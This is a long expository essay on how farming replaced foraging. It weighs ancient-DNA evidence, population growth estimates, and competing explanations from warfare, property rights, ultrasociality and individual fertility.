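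An earlier study of a single maternal lineage also suggested that farming spread mainly through farmers' children (demic spread). Isern and colleagues chose haplogroup K because it was almost absent among European foragers and most common in Syria. They found that its frequency among early farmers changed with distance much as a mainly demic model predicts, and attributed only about 1 or 2 per cent of the speed of farming's spread to copying.

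The DNA can't show why so few foragers became farmers. They may have seen how farmers lived and rejected it, or farmers may have refused to share land and seed. Some of those who did convert may have had no choice. The archaeologist Stephen Shennan, whose book michaelgheller quotes in *Farmers, Evolution, Property Rights*, thinks farming was hard for outsiders to take up because people had developed it over thousands of years and passed it on to their children as a whole way of life. He finds even less evidence of farmers becoming foragers. If he is right, the abandonment rate m was also low, and farming could spread with very few people switching between the two ways of life.

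### Mixing increased after the farmers arrived

Foragers were still around after farmers arrived. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, studied 67 prehistoric people, 16 foragers and 51 farmers, from sites between Anatolia and central Europe. They simulated six histories in which mixing was constant or changed over time or distance. In the best match, the two groups hardly mixed when farmers first reached a place and mixed more over the following generations. This history had a probability of 0.77 among the six. Mixing rose for perhaps 1,750 years, though the data are compatible with anything from 50 to 3,400, and even at its height probably involved no more than a tenth of contacts between the two groups.

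In the same simulations, farmers were about five times as numerous as foragers, and the two groups competed for only about a fifth of their resources. The fivefold figure is for effective population size, a genetic measure that can differ a lot from a headcount, so it doesn't directly contradict the twenty-to-one ratio from ethnographic records. But if five to one is closer to the truth, farmers had less of an advantage in numbers than Levine and Modica's argument about surplus might suggest. Each farmer would have needed a fifth of a forager's surplus, rather than a twentieth, to match the foragers' total. The simulations also worked much better when about 2 per cent of farmers' moves were long, averaging 800 km, which fits the idea that farming advanced partly in leaps.

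Evidence from Spain and Portugal also suggests that local mixing came later. One of the first farmers in Spain had forager ancestry closer to that of a forager from Hungary than to that of foragers further west. This farmer's ancestors had presumably mixed with foragers on the way to Spain. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that forager ancestry increased in later Neolithic Iberia and came more from western foragers.

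Some forager and farmer communities stayed apart for a long time. Tsoupas and colleagues' data from Blätterhöhle, a cave in western Germany, include a forager who lived about 5,700 years ago and two farmers from about a century earlier. By then farmers had been in the region for over a thousand years. LaPolice and colleagues report that some late Neolithic farmers from the same cave had up to 85 per cent forager ancestry, and that the share at Mont-Aimé in north-eastern France was 50 to 63 per cent. They think a few farmers in such places may have gone back to foraging.

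### Where farming spread differently

In the Near East, several local populations became farmers without being replaced. The early farming centres there had genetically distinct populations, with the early farmers of Iran differing from those of the Aegean. Foragers in Anatolia took up farming, and their descendants later carried it into Europe. At Boncuklu in central Anatolia, people grew crops on a small scale around 10,000 years ago while still hunting and gathering. Unless each population developed farming independently, crops, animals and know-how must have passed between some of them. Once a local group took up farming, its own population growth could have accounted for most of the later spread, for the reason LaPolice and colleagues give.

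The farmers' advance stopped for centuries in northern Europe. The Linear Pottery people, the first farmers of central Europe, had crossed the plains there by about 6,800 years ago, but farming didn't reach southern Scandinavia, Britain or Ireland until about 6,000 years ago. Wheat and barley from the Near East grew poorly in cold, wet places, and the north had more foragers. *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic* (Aoki 2020) shows that competition from foragers would slow the farmers' advance. Shennan adds that farmers who had learned everything from their parents may have found it hard to imagine farming differently.

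The northern foragers had plenty of time to copy farming if they had been willing and able. In Scandinavia and Atlantic France, DNA from foragers who had farming neighbours shows no farmer ancestry, so intermarriage seems to have brought foragers into farming villages and not the reverse. The delay is hard to explain if farming was an obvious improvement that people adopted once they saw it. It is also a problem for the simplest version of the wave of advance, in which farmers never stop advancing.

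Southern Africa may be a better example of copying. *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition* traces the southward spread of domestic animals from Leopard Cave in Namibia, where the oldest date is about 280 BC, and attributes most of it to cultural diffusion. A forager can probably fit livestock into a mobile life more easily than a field of wheat. The European result therefore shouldn't be applied to every region or every kind of food production.

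### Did farmers really grow faster?

The wave of advance depends on farmers multiplying by 2 or 3 per cent a year on new land. Bocquet-Appel's evidence of higher fertility from cemeteries supports this, and radiocarbon dates provide a separate check. More people leave behind more charcoal, bones and seeds, so the number of dated samples from a period is a rough guide to its population. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, compared the largest set of European cemeteries then analysed with the radiocarbon record. Both showed faster growth after farming arrived, and they correlated significantly. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* finds a marked change in the growth rate about a century after the first evidence of rice farming.

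But Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found no long-run difference in population growth between farmers and foragers. They used 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived entirely by foraging between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. The population there grew by 0.041 per cent a year, enough to double every 1,700 years. The population of Europeans who were farming or taking up farming grew at about the same rate. Bettinger's commentary, *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists* (2016), calls population growth perhaps the most telling measure of evolutionary success, and by that measure these foragers did as well as Europe's farmers.

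The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because tiny changes in births or deaths have large effects on growth. Zahid and colleagues calculate that with the death rates of modern foragers, women would need 4.11 children on average for the population to grow by 0.04 per cent a year. With 4.15 children, it would grow twice as fast. On the same assumptions, the two additional births per woman that Bocquet-Appel estimates would raise growth to about 1.6 per cent a year, which isn't far below what the wave of advance requires. Deaths must have caught up with births eventually, but perhaps after a delay.

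During that delay a farming population could boom. Suppose it grows by 1.6 per cent a year for a century and then, as disease spreads and the soil wears out, shrinks by 0.35 per cent a year for the next four centuries. Over the five hundred years it grows by an average of 0.04 per cent a year, the same rate as the foragers of Wyoming. But at the end of the first century there are five times as many farmers as at the start, and many of their children have already left to look for land. Those who find it start a boom of their own. The edge of the farmed area could therefore keep advancing even while the older villages emptied.

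*Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes a central Mediterranean population that began to grow about 8,100 years ago, peaked around 7,500 years ago and then declined for about a thousand years. Tsoupas and colleagues mention a crisis among the Linear Pottery farmers around 7,000 years ago, with massacres, mass graves and many abandoned settlements.

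The evidence is mixed, however. Foragers had booms too. In Wyoming and Colorado, their numbers sometimes rose or fell more than ten times as fast as the long-run rate, though they stayed within a factor of 1.5 of the trend about 90 per cent of the time. Zahid and colleagues also note that growth across North America did not depart strongly from its long-run rate while farming was beginning there. Local booms at different times might cancel out over a whole continent, but the continental figures are not evidence that they happened.

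Population growth also sometimes came before farming. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* argues that rising numbers led people there to domesticate plants. In the Near East, according to Davison and colleagues, the population began to rise about 15,000 years ago among foragers who were settling down. Growth may have been a cause of farming in these places, but it was more likely an effect in regions that farmers entered later.

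Little can also be inferred from equal long-run growth rates about what happened when farmers and foragers met. In a Malthusian economy, long-run growth depends on how fast the land's capacity to support people rises, for example through better tools or a milder climate. Zahid and colleagues suggest that the global climate, or something in human biology, set the common rate. Neither the farmers' nor the foragers' long-run rate indicates how fast a few families would multiply in a valley with spare farmland, which is the growth that matters for the wave of advance. In Europe, farmers probably had a temporary advantage that they regained each time they reached new land, unlike the steady 0.45 per cent a year in the thousand-year example.

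### Replacement without competing groups

The DNA is strong evidence against the idea that large numbers of European foragers judged farming better and took it up. It fits the view that farming spread because farmers left more descendants, whether or not those descendants lived well.

That is only part of what theories of group selection claim. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, argues that competition between political communities drove the transition to farming, a reading of the evidence he describes as at least plausible. Farming societies grew, fought foragers over land and usually won, and the foragers had to move away, die or become farmers themselves. The ancestry of Neolithic Europeans supports his view that farmers ended up with most of the land, and suggests that foragers rarely became farmers. It gives much less support to the idea that communities competed as groups.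 Tsoupas and colleagues' estimate of limited competition for resources, and the long periods when foragers and farmers lived near each other, suggest that in many places farmers settled land that foragers used lightly or not at all.

Group selection could have produced the same ancestry. If well-organised farming villages had founded new villages and pushed foragers off the land between them, Anatolian ancestry would have spread north-west and thinned out with distance, as it did. The same pattern would have appeared if each household had looked after itself, raised one more surviving child than a forager household and sent its grown children to the next patch of good soil. Shennan favours something close to this second account, with small groups of largely independent households in which parents passed on their fields, animals and knowledge to their children. The wave-of-advance model doesn't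 need competing groups either. Its formula contains only a growth rate and a measure of how far people move, which are enough to produce a front that advances by about a kilometre a year.

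## Why could foraging groups not carry on beside farmers?

Farmers can settle on spare land without disturbing the foragers around them. In parts of Europe, farmers and foragers lived near each other for centuries, and most foragers in California and Australia never farmed before Europeans arrived. But in most other places suited to crops, farming eventually replaced foraging. Several theorists think this happened because farming by one group changes what its neighbours can do, even if those neighbours don't want to farm.

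### A stable climate and a ratchet

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, begin by arguing that the climate kept people from farming during the last ice age, even though people as capable as we are lived through some 30,000 years of it. Temperatures could jump or fall within a decade or two. Sea temperatures off California swung by about 8°C, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene, the warm period that began some 11,600 years ago. The air was also drier and held about a quarter less carbon dioxide than at the start of the Holocene, so plants grew less. Floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade. People could gather whatever did well that year, but they couldn't spend generations improving one or two crops.

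When the climate settled, farming became possible. Richerson and colleagues argue that competition then made it compulsory in the long run, because populations fill their land quickly. A population that starts at 1 per cent of what its land can support and can grow by up to 1 per cent a year reaches 99 per cent of that limit in about 920 years. If an invention then doubles the limit, the population reaches 99 per cent of the new limit in about another 460 years. Over thousands of years, population size therefore depends on how fast people find ways to get more food from the same land.

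A group that finds a way to get more food from its land becomes more densely populated than its neighbours and wants more land. It may buy land from them, persuade them to farm, or use its greater numbers to drive them out. It can also harm them without fighting, because farmers hunt too, and a dense population of farmers can kill most of the game that foragers depend on. Richerson and colleagues call this process a "competitive ratchet".

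Farming doesn't have to improve anyone's life for the ratchet to work. In one version of Richerson and colleagues' model, people innovate when food runs short. With their illustrative values, income per head settles only a fifth above bare subsistence, while the population grows by 0.04 per cent a year. Zahid and colleagues found the same rate for both foragers and farmers. Other values would give other rates, so the match may be luck, but slow long-run growth is at least compatible with constant pressure on land.

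The evidence for the climate half of the theory is good. Every known independent origin of farming came after the ice age. In the Levant, settled foragers called the Natufians made heavy use of wild plants during a warm spell late in the ice age, then became mobile again when the cold returned for more than a thousand years.

The claim that farming was compulsory is harder to test. The Jomon people of Japan lived in settled villages 11,000 years ago and ate large amounts of plant food, but fully developed farming arrived only about 2,500 years ago. Maize never spread from the American Southwest to California, although the irrigation methods used to grow it needed only modest changes to work there. People also gave up farming for foraging in parts of the Great Basin in the western United States, and in southern Sweden between 2,400 and 1,800 years ago. Richerson and colleagues reply that such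 reversals are rare and that many things could delay farming, including disease, a lack of suitable plants and slow-changing social customs. Each of these is plausible, but if farming can be delayed for ten thousand years and for this many reasons, hardly any local history could count against the theory.

### Defences that threaten the neighbours

Rowthorn and Seabright (2010), in *Property Rights, Warfare and the Neolithic Transition*, think the pressure on foragers came from the weapons farmers needed for defence, which also made farmers more dangerous to everyone nearby. Foragers under attack can escape into the forest and lose little, but farmers would lose their houses, fields and stored food, so they have to stand guard. A club is as useful for raiding as for keeping raiders out, and a walled village gives its own raiders somewhere safe to return to.

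The model has two groups of equal size. Each divides its labour between hunting, farming and war, where war means both stealing food and preventing theft. Each extra hour of hunting or farming adds less food than the one before. The group that puts more labour into war takes a larger share of the other's food, and a change in the balance of power can affect crops more than game. Fighting destroys nothing, and neither group's population changes.

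A better technology can leave people with less to eat if they have to spend time guarding what they produce. Suppose farming raises the amount of food a group can produce by a fifth, and output is proportional to labour. If guarding the harvest takes more than a sixth of the group's time, everyone has less food than before. In the full model, this happens only if crops are much easier to lose than game. For example, if output rises with the square root of labour, a shift in the balance of power must make a group lose more than twice as large a share of its crops as of its game. Even then, the loss is temporary, because consumption eventually recovers as farming keeps improving.

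Rowthorn and Seabright show why groups would adopt the technology anyway. In their example, both groups already combine hunting with farming, and a small improvement in farming becomes available. The first number in each cell is the change in the group's own consumption and the second is the change in its neighbour's, both per unit of improvement.

| | Neighbour doesn't adopt | Neighbour adopts |
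|---|---|---|
| **Group doesn't adopt** | 0, 0 | −2.87, +2.51 |
| **Group adopts** | +2.51, −2.87 | −0.36, −0.36 |

A group that adopts farming is 2.51 better off, whatever its neighbour does, but it leaves its neighbour 2.87 worse off. If both adopt it, each ends up 0.36 worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would benefit from an agreement not to farm but each would gain by breaking it. Rowthorn and Seabright think the same logic partly explains later arms races, including those between states.

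The numbers in the table come from the most extreme of their four cases, in which war takes up 55 per cent of all labour when people have least to eat. They consider two milder cases more realistic, in which war takes up 22 and 33 per cent of labour at that point. Consumption falls in those cases too, though by less, and in the remaining case it never falls.

As evidence that farmers spent heavily on defence, they point to Jericho, where an early farming settlement had walls and a massive ditch that people cut into rock without metal tools. Banpo, a small Neolithic village in central China, also had a massive ditch. These were huge efforts for small communities, although walls and ditches can also hold back floodwater. We can't tell from two sites whether ordinary villages spent a fifth of their labour on defence, and guarding herds or patrolling fields leaves almost no trace.

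DNA evidence from Europe is a bigger problem for the theory. If foragers had taken up farming to keep up with dangerous neighbours, Europe's early farmers should have had a lot of local forager ancestry, but most had little. The theory fits parts of the Near East better, where several local populations did become farmers. Collins, in *Warfare and the transition to agriculture*, doubts that the theory is needed, because farmers' higher birth rates might be a sufficient explanation.

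### Was early farming worth the work?

Early farming may not have been productive enough to reward the people who did it. Farmers got more food from each hectare than foragers did, but people deciding how to spend the day would also care how much food they got for each hour of work. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, estimated the food gained per hour from records of recent foragers and of farmers who used only hand tools.

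A fair comparison has to include more than the time spent in the field. Suppose an hour of field work yields grain worth 2,000 calories, but seed and storage losses take a fifth of the harvest. The farmer then works an hour and a quarter for every 2,000 calories she can eat. If she has to wait half a year for the food, and values food a year away about 20 per cent less than food today, the delay is equivalent to adding about a tenth to that labour time. Husking and grinding the grain might take another hour. Bowles also deducts 8 per cent from farmers' yields, compared with 2 per cent from foragers', because farmers depend on few crops and suffer more when one fails. After these adjustments, the farmer gets the equivalent of about 775 calories per hour of work.

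A press release from the Santa Fe Institute (2011), where Bowles works, put foragers about 50 per cent ahead of farmers. The Associated Press (2011) reported that farming produced about three-fifths as much food as foraging. These figures are rough, but most of the likely errors make farming look better. The farmers in the records had metal tools and better crops. In wild einkorn, an early wheat, 46 per cent of the harvest is edible, compared with 76 per cent in the modern domesticated kind. Recent foragers mostly live on poor land because farmers took the better land. Some of the recent farmers were also short of land, which would make farming look worse, but Bowles adjusted for this.

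Skeletons alone can't show whether early farming was efficient. Bowles pointed out in New Scientist (2011) that even efficient farmers might have been unhealthy because they lived close to each other and their animals.

A little farming could still have been worthwhile. *Spread of the cycles* describes how foragers find less food with each extra hour as a region fills up, while early farmers with plenty of spare land get about as much from each extra hour as from the last. Above a certain population density, the last few hours of the week are better spent on a garden, even if foraging still yields more food per hour on average. But people can drop the garden if their numbers fall, so this explains why many groups farmed a little for thousands of years better than why they came to depend on farming. Rulers can't have forced them to depend on it, since farming began millennia before any government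 was strong enough to do so.

### Farming and property needed each other

Bowles and Choi (2013), in *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene*, think foragers lacked the private ownership that would have made farming worthwhile. They argue that mobile foragers almost certainly shared most of their food. In a band of twenty that shares everything equally, a woman who clears a field and tends it for months gets only a twentieth of her harvest, which is hardly worth the trouble. She would do better in a group that let her keep it. But foragers' food is hard to own, because game moves around and wild plants are scattered over large areas. A field, a house or a goat is much easier to mark out and defend.

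Farming therefore needed property, which in turn needed something like farming. A lone farmer among people who share would lose her crop to them, and someone who claimed a stretch of forest would spend more time arguing about it than the claim was worth. Bowles and Choi simulated groups of early foragers to see how farming and property could have started despite this. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary (2013), neither farming nor property rights produced the other by itself, so the two had to develop together.

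Groups matter here in a way they don't in the wave-of-advance model, because respect for property works only if most people in a group go along with it. The change to farming therefore has to happen one group at a time. Once a group has changed, its members still have to work harder for their food, but the group may grow faster. WGBH's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013) reports Bowles's explanation that raising children is much less work for people who don't have to keep moving. Bowles also thinks farming groups were stronger in war. Farming could then have spread, despite bringing in less food per hour, because farming groups grew larger and won more fights.

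Archaeologists have found private storage and signs of family-owned fields in early farming villages, as the theory predicts. However, a storeroom inside a house doesn't prove that its residents could refuse to share what they stored. Settled foraging was important in southwest Asia between 15,000 and 13,000 years ago, according to *The economics of early inequality*. People who stay in one place can build houses and store wild food, so ownership may have begun with settlement, before anyone farmed.

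Farming was absent from California and parts of Australia, although Bowles's study of early yields names both as places where some foragers relied on stored food and recognised individual property. This is awkward for the theory that farming needed property. If these foragers had suitable property rights and still didn't farm, something else was missing. According to WGBH, Bowles admits that the theory is only an informed one.

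In 2015, Elizabeth Gallagher, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas explored Bowles and Choi's model under a much wider range of assumptions. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did humans go from foraging to farming?* reports that property rights, small groups and "conservatism" (a tendency to stick to existing customs) all influenced whether farming emerged. Farming could emerge without being more productive than foraging.

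New customs can more easily become common by chance in a small group. Suppose each adult has a 5 per cent chance of both trying farming and respecting other people's crops. The chance that a majority does both is about 1 in 860 in a group of five, but about 1 in 5.5 million in a group of fifteen. Conservatism makes people reluctant to try anything new, but it helps a group keep the new customs once most of its members have them. It also keeps groups different from each other, which selection between groups requires.

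The 2015 result strengthens the case that Bowles and Choi's conclusion doesn't depend on one particular set of parameter values. It is weaker evidence about the Neolithic, because both studies use essentially the same model and would share any mistake in it.

### Land, arms or rules

These theories disagree about what gave farming groups their advantage, and so about what could have protected foragers. Richerson and colleagues attribute the advantage to food per hectare. Foragers could hold out where wild food supported nearly as many people as crops would, which may be one reason they lasted so long in acorn-rich California. They couldn't protect themselves just by deciding not to farm, because the pressure came from their neighbours' numbers.

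In Rowthorn and Seabright's model, groups never get larger. Arms give them a bigger share of the food, but the model leaves open whether they use it to raise more children. An enforceable agreement would protect everyone in this model. Distance might too, since villages a week's walk apart have little reason to fear each other.

In Bowles and Choi's account, the rules changed before the population grew. A neighbouring farming group does not stop foragers from sharing and foraging until it outgrows or attacks them, so the danger to foragers would have been small at first and increased later. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd also give rules an important part in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene* (2001), where they apply the ratchet to social institutions. They argue that societies with more cooperation and division of labour generally out-compete those with less, and mention that tribal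 people often express shock at what members of large, unequal societies put up with.

The theories can also be combined. Property might get farming started in a few small groups, higher population density might then push their neighbours off good land, and the need to defend crops might keep everyone poor. The editors' introduction to a recent collection of research, *Unravelling domestication*, warns that no single cause can explain farming in places as different as tropical forests, deserts and high mountains. A combination is more realistic but harder to test, because almost any evidence about one of its parts can be made to fit it.

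### How violent were early farmers?

Evidence of violence should help distinguish the theories. If farmers took land by force, we should find signs of fighting where they met foragers. If defence was the main burden, farmers should have fought or feared each other.

The clearest early evidence of violence in Europe comes from massacres among the Linear Pottery farmers, long after farmers had settled central Europe. The victims were farmers, and the attackers probably were too. That fits Rowthorn and Seabright's account of farmers who threatened each other, but it doesn't show that farmers had taken the land from foragers by force. Their model doesn't require much fighting. Well-guarded villages might leave few injured skeletons and still lose a lot of labour to defence.

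In eastern North America, violence and plant-growing seem to have increased together. UConn Today's *As Farming Developed, So Did Cooperation* describes a study by Elic Weitzel, Stephen Carmody and colleagues of the period between 7,500 and 5,000 years ago. People gathered in the most productive places, began to manage plants, and took scalps, hands, feet and heads from defeated enemies. Later they spread out again and this trophy-taking declined. Weitzel attributes the violence to dense, predictable crops, which are worth defending and attacking. But the most productive places were also the most crowded, and crowding could have caused both the fighting and the interest in plants. The decline also shows that people could escape some of the pressure if they had somewhere else to go.

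Genetic evidence suggests that competition between groups of men became intense later on. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* describes a bottleneck in the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. At its most extreme, the effective population of women was 17 times that of men. One explanation is that people increasingly organised themselves into clans of related men, and that when a clan lost to its rivals, its male line disappeared. That would be selection between groups in the narrow sense. Another possible explanation is that a few powerful men in each community fathered most of the sons. Neither explanation requires a massacre. The bottleneck also affected societies that had long been farming, so it can't show how farming first replaced foraging.

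There is less evidence of violence within villages, partly because a fractured skull seldom shows whether the attacker was a neighbour or an outsider. Property must have given neighbours more to quarrel about. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* connects the rise of farming with property rights enforced by mediators, whom a community needs only if its members can't settle their disputes alone. Bowles also thinks theft from stores may have caused significant losses at first, though he couldn't measure it and left it out of his estimate of storage losses. If it was common, the first farmers got even less for their work than he estimated.

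## Does the spread of farming need group selection, or is individual reproduction enough?

The economists John Gowdy and Lisi Krall think competition between farming groups reshaped human society along much the same lines as ant and termite societies. In *The economic origins of ultrasociality* (2015), they call a species "ultrasocial" if it has a complex division of labour and lives almost entirely on what it grows. Only people and a few social insects qualify. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article in 2016 with replies from other researchers, several of whom thought ordinary individual reproduction could explain the same facts.

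### Farmers and ants

Gowdy and Krall argue that once a species grows its own food, some of its groups can get more out of farming than others. They can manage inputs such as soil, water and seed, and split the work among specialists. They may also get increasing returns to scale, where doubling the number of workers more than doubles the output. Suppose a ditch that waters everyone's fields takes 2,000 days of work to dig. Twenty workers would each have to dig for a hundred days, but two hundred workers would each dig for only ten. Large groups could therefore outgrow small ones, and the people in them would end up doing narrow jobs in a system they didn't control. Gowdy and Krall describe this as a loss of individual autonomy, which they also see in the insects.

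Increasing returns can occur in the same village as the diminishing returns of Malthusian models, in which each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. As the village grows, each person has less work to do on a shared ditch, but the fields get more crowded. Timing is a bigger problem for the argument from increasing returns, because city-states with full-time specialists appeared thousands of years after farming began. The advantages of specialisation therefore can't have done much to start farming or to carry it across Europe.

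Farming also doesn't always lead to such societies. The anthropologist Hal Levine points out in his reply that people in parts of the Amazon and New Guinea still grow gardens without much social stratification. He thinks societies like these became states only through warfare and ambitious elites. Gowdy himself, in *The Ultrasocial Origin of Our Existential Crisis*, says that caste systems, state religions and the power of elites reinforced the new hierarchies. If so, some of the loss of autonomy may have benefited the people at the top without helping the group.

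Another weakness of the insect comparison is that human farmers have children of their own, and what is good for those children may be bad for the village. Most worker ants never reproduce, so their genes reach the next generation only if the colony does well. In another reply, Pamela Lyon and Linnda Caporael argue that highly social animals differ so much in who reproduces that similar-looking societies probably arose from different evolutionary forces.

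### Worse lives don't imply group selection

In Gowdy and Krall's account, farming made individuals sicker and less free but made their groups larger and more productive. This pattern does not by itself show that selection between groups overrode the interests of individuals.

Farming could spread without group selection even if it made people worse off, because natural selection acts on surviving offspring and not on quality of life. Krasnow (2016), in *Ultrasociality without group selection*, compares the spread of farming to modern diets. People's appetites lead them to eat hamburgers that give them heart attacks, and nobody thinks group selection is needed to explain that.

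Kovaka, Santana and colleagues (2016), in *Agriculture increases individual fitness*, make the same distinction. They also use rational choice to argue that a series of sensible decisions by individuals can lead to a way of life nobody wanted. And they object that Gowdy and Krall treat farming as a collective activity that people undertook for the good of the group. At Çatalhöyük, a very large Neolithic settlement in what is now Turkey, households worked their own small plots and stored everything except meat privately. Because they kept what they grew, their hard work doesn't need a group-level explanation.

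Sheskin, Lambert and Baumard (2016) argue in *Biological markets explain human ultrasociality* that large groups arise through a biological market, in which individuals choose whom to cooperate with and do better when they have more potential partners. If one person in a hundred has a skill you need, the chance of finding at least one such person is about 22 per cent in a band of 25 and above 99 per cent in a town of 500. People might therefore crowd together because it helps them raise children, even if they dislike much of what comes with it. Sheskin and colleagues point out that many of the costs Gowdy and Krall list, such as patriarchy, lower the quality of life without lowering fitness.

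That is true of some harms but perhaps not all. One explanation of the bottleneck in the Y chromosome is that powerful men fathered most of the sons in later Neolithic societies. If so, living under them severely reduced the fitness of other men. The average farmer could still have left more descendants than the average forager, but a theory based on individual advantage would have to explain why these other men stayed.

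Gowdy and Krall answer that they too separate fitness from well-being. In their view, a group can become fitter while its average member becomes worse off. This fairly answers the charge that they confuse the two, but it leaves them without their main evidence, farmers' poor health. Everyone in the debate now agrees that farmers could be worse off and more numerous. Poor health is equally compatible with selection on individuals and selection on groups, so settling the dispute requires other evidence.

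The idea that farming could spread without anyone intending it also predates this debate, and it doesn't require competition between groups. The archaeologist David Rindos argued for it in *The Origins of Agriculture* (1984). People who gather a plant also scatter its seeds and clear away its competitors. Plants that do well under this treatment become more common near people, and the plants and people come to depend on each other. *Human-Plant Coevolution* models a process of this kind. People improve the plants they use, but only after a delay, as the plants multiply and evolve. The human population then grows and puts pressure on old and new foods alike, which gives people more reason to tend the plants.

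### More children among the Agta

The best evidence that farming can increase an individual's reproductive success comes from living people. Camps of the Agta, in the Philippines, differ in how often they move and how much they farm. In *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*, Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016) used these differences to compare people from the same population at different stages of the shift to settled farming. They tested the blood of 345 Agta for signs of illness and recorded births and deaths.

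As archaeologists would expect, settled Agta had more viral infections and more parasitic worms, and more of their children died. But settled mothers had more births, as did mothers who took part in farming. The extra births outnumbered the extra deaths, so these mothers had more surviving children.

Page and colleagues call this a trade-off between the quality and the quantity of offspring. If births rise by a quarter, survival can fall by up to a fifth, say from 75 to 60 per cent, before a mother has fewer surviving children. The trade-off may have been much harsher in the Levant. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* estimates from Bocquet-Appel's cemetery data that births there rose from 4.5 to 10 per woman. In a population of constant size, about two children per woman survive to have children of their own. That would be 44 per cent of children at the lower birth rate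 and 20 per cent at the higher one.

The proposed biological mechanism acts on individual women. *Impact of energy availability and physical activity on variation in fertility* describes how heavy work and scarce food can delay or suppress reproduction. Women who gain weight while breastfeeding become fertile again sooner, and technologies that save women work often raise fertility. A settled mother might therefore conceive again earlier because she has more food or walks less, whatever happens to the camp as a whole. Farming doesn't always raise fertility, though. The Lese of central Africa are subsistence farmers with low fertility, and poor nutrition among Lese women is associated with low levels of progesterone, a hormone needed for pregnancy.

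It is also unclear how the mechanism fits with the finding by Dyble, Thorley and colleagues, in *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time*, that Agta who farm more have less leisure. Farm work may take more time but less energy than foraging on the move, or the extra food may more than make up for the extra work. Either way, the same people have less leisure, more illness and more surviving children.

 

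The Agta evidence is observational, though. Women with many small children may settle because moving camp is hard, so the children could be a cause of settling as well as a result. The Agta also live in a modern state with markets and neighbours who farm, so their experience can't establish why people first farmed. But Agta mothers who settled left more surviving children than mothers who kept moving, and this didn't require one camp to defeat another. That removes the main reason for thinking that group selection must have been involved in the spread of farming.

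### Does a farmer gain whatever the group does?

One way to separate the two views is to ask whether farming gives a person more children whatever the rest of the group does, or only if the group farms too. We can't tell which from village growth alone. In a simple example, two villages have 100 adults each, with 80 farmers in one and 20 in the other. Nobody moves or changes occupation, and children take up their parents' occupation. The table gives the number of surviving children per adult under three assumptions.

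| | Farming helps only the farmer | Farming helps everyone in the village equally | Farming costs the farmer but helps the village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer, mostly farming village | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Forager, mostly farming village | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.24 |
| Farmer, mostly foraging village | 1.20 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Forager, mostly foraging village | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Size of the two villages afterwards | 116 and 104 | 116 and 104 | 116 and 104 |
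| Farmers' share of everyone, at first 50% | 54.5% | 51.6% | 50.2% |

The villages grow by the same amounts in all three cases, so the between-group term in the Price equation is also the same, about 1.6 percentage points. It doesn't distinguish a village that gains as a group from one that simply contains more people of the kind who have more children.

In the third case, farmers in both villages have fewer surviving children than foragers in the same village. Yet across the two villages together, farmers average 1.104 surviving children and foragers 1.096, because most farmers live in the village that is doing well. One side can therefore say that farming raises individual fitness on average, while the other says that farmers do worse within every group and that farming spreads only because of differences between groups, and both are right. Telling the first case from the third requires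 comparing farmers with foragers in the same group.

A large study of living populations comes close to doing this. Page, Ringen and colleagues (2024), in *Women’s subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters*, collected data on 10,250 women in 27 small-scale societies. They estimated how many births each woman would have by age 60, then looked at whether women who farmed more than others in their own society had more children.

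On average, women who farmed more had more births. A woman whose share of farming activities was one standard deviation above her society's average had about 0.33 more births, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.60. More foraging was associated with 0.35 fewer births, but that range included zero. If women who would otherwise have 4.6 births had 0.33 more, and child survival didn't change, the farming population would grow about 0.28 per cent a year faster, assuming 25-year generations. At that rate, farming would go from 10 to 90 per cent of a population in roughly 1,600 years. This is a rough illustration, because the study counted births rather than surviving children, and among the Agta survival got worse.

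The differences between whole societies were much less clear. Women had an estimated 4.6 births each among hunter-gatherers, 5.6 among horticulturalists (who farm with simple methods) and 4.1 among intensive farmers, with wide, overlapping ranges. If farming mainly helped groups, one might expect a clearer difference between farming societies and others. But involvement in markets could hide such a difference, since women in the societies most involved in markets had about two fewer births than women in the least involved.

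The link between farming and births was also stronger in many foraging and horticultural societies than in some societies of intensive farmers. If farming raised births only where most people farmed, we would expect the opposite. So the evidence favours the first column of the table, at least for births in the modern world, because women who farm seem to have more births even where farming isn't the main way of life. The result doesn't hold in every society, however, and most of these women probably live under governments that would punish someone for taking their crops, a protection that a woman who planted a field 10,000 years ago couldn't count on.

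### Rules that pay only when shared

Respect for other people's stored crops differs from farming itself because a household benefits when its neighbours refrain from stealing, not when it refrains itself. In a village of thieves, a lone honest household does worse than everyone else because it loses its grain and steals none back. In a village where everyone else respects stores and punishes theft, an honest household keeps its harvest and a thief may lose more than he takes.

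Honesty or theft can persist as a village's custom once most people follow it, much like the drinking norms in Boyd and Richerson's model. Individual advantage maintains whichever custom is already common, but it doesn't favour one kind of village over the other. If honest villages grow more food and raise more children, honesty can spread because those villages grow and found new ones. That makes honesty a much better candidate for group selection than planting a few seeds. Duties to maintain a shared ditch and help defend the village are similar, because one household can do little by itself.

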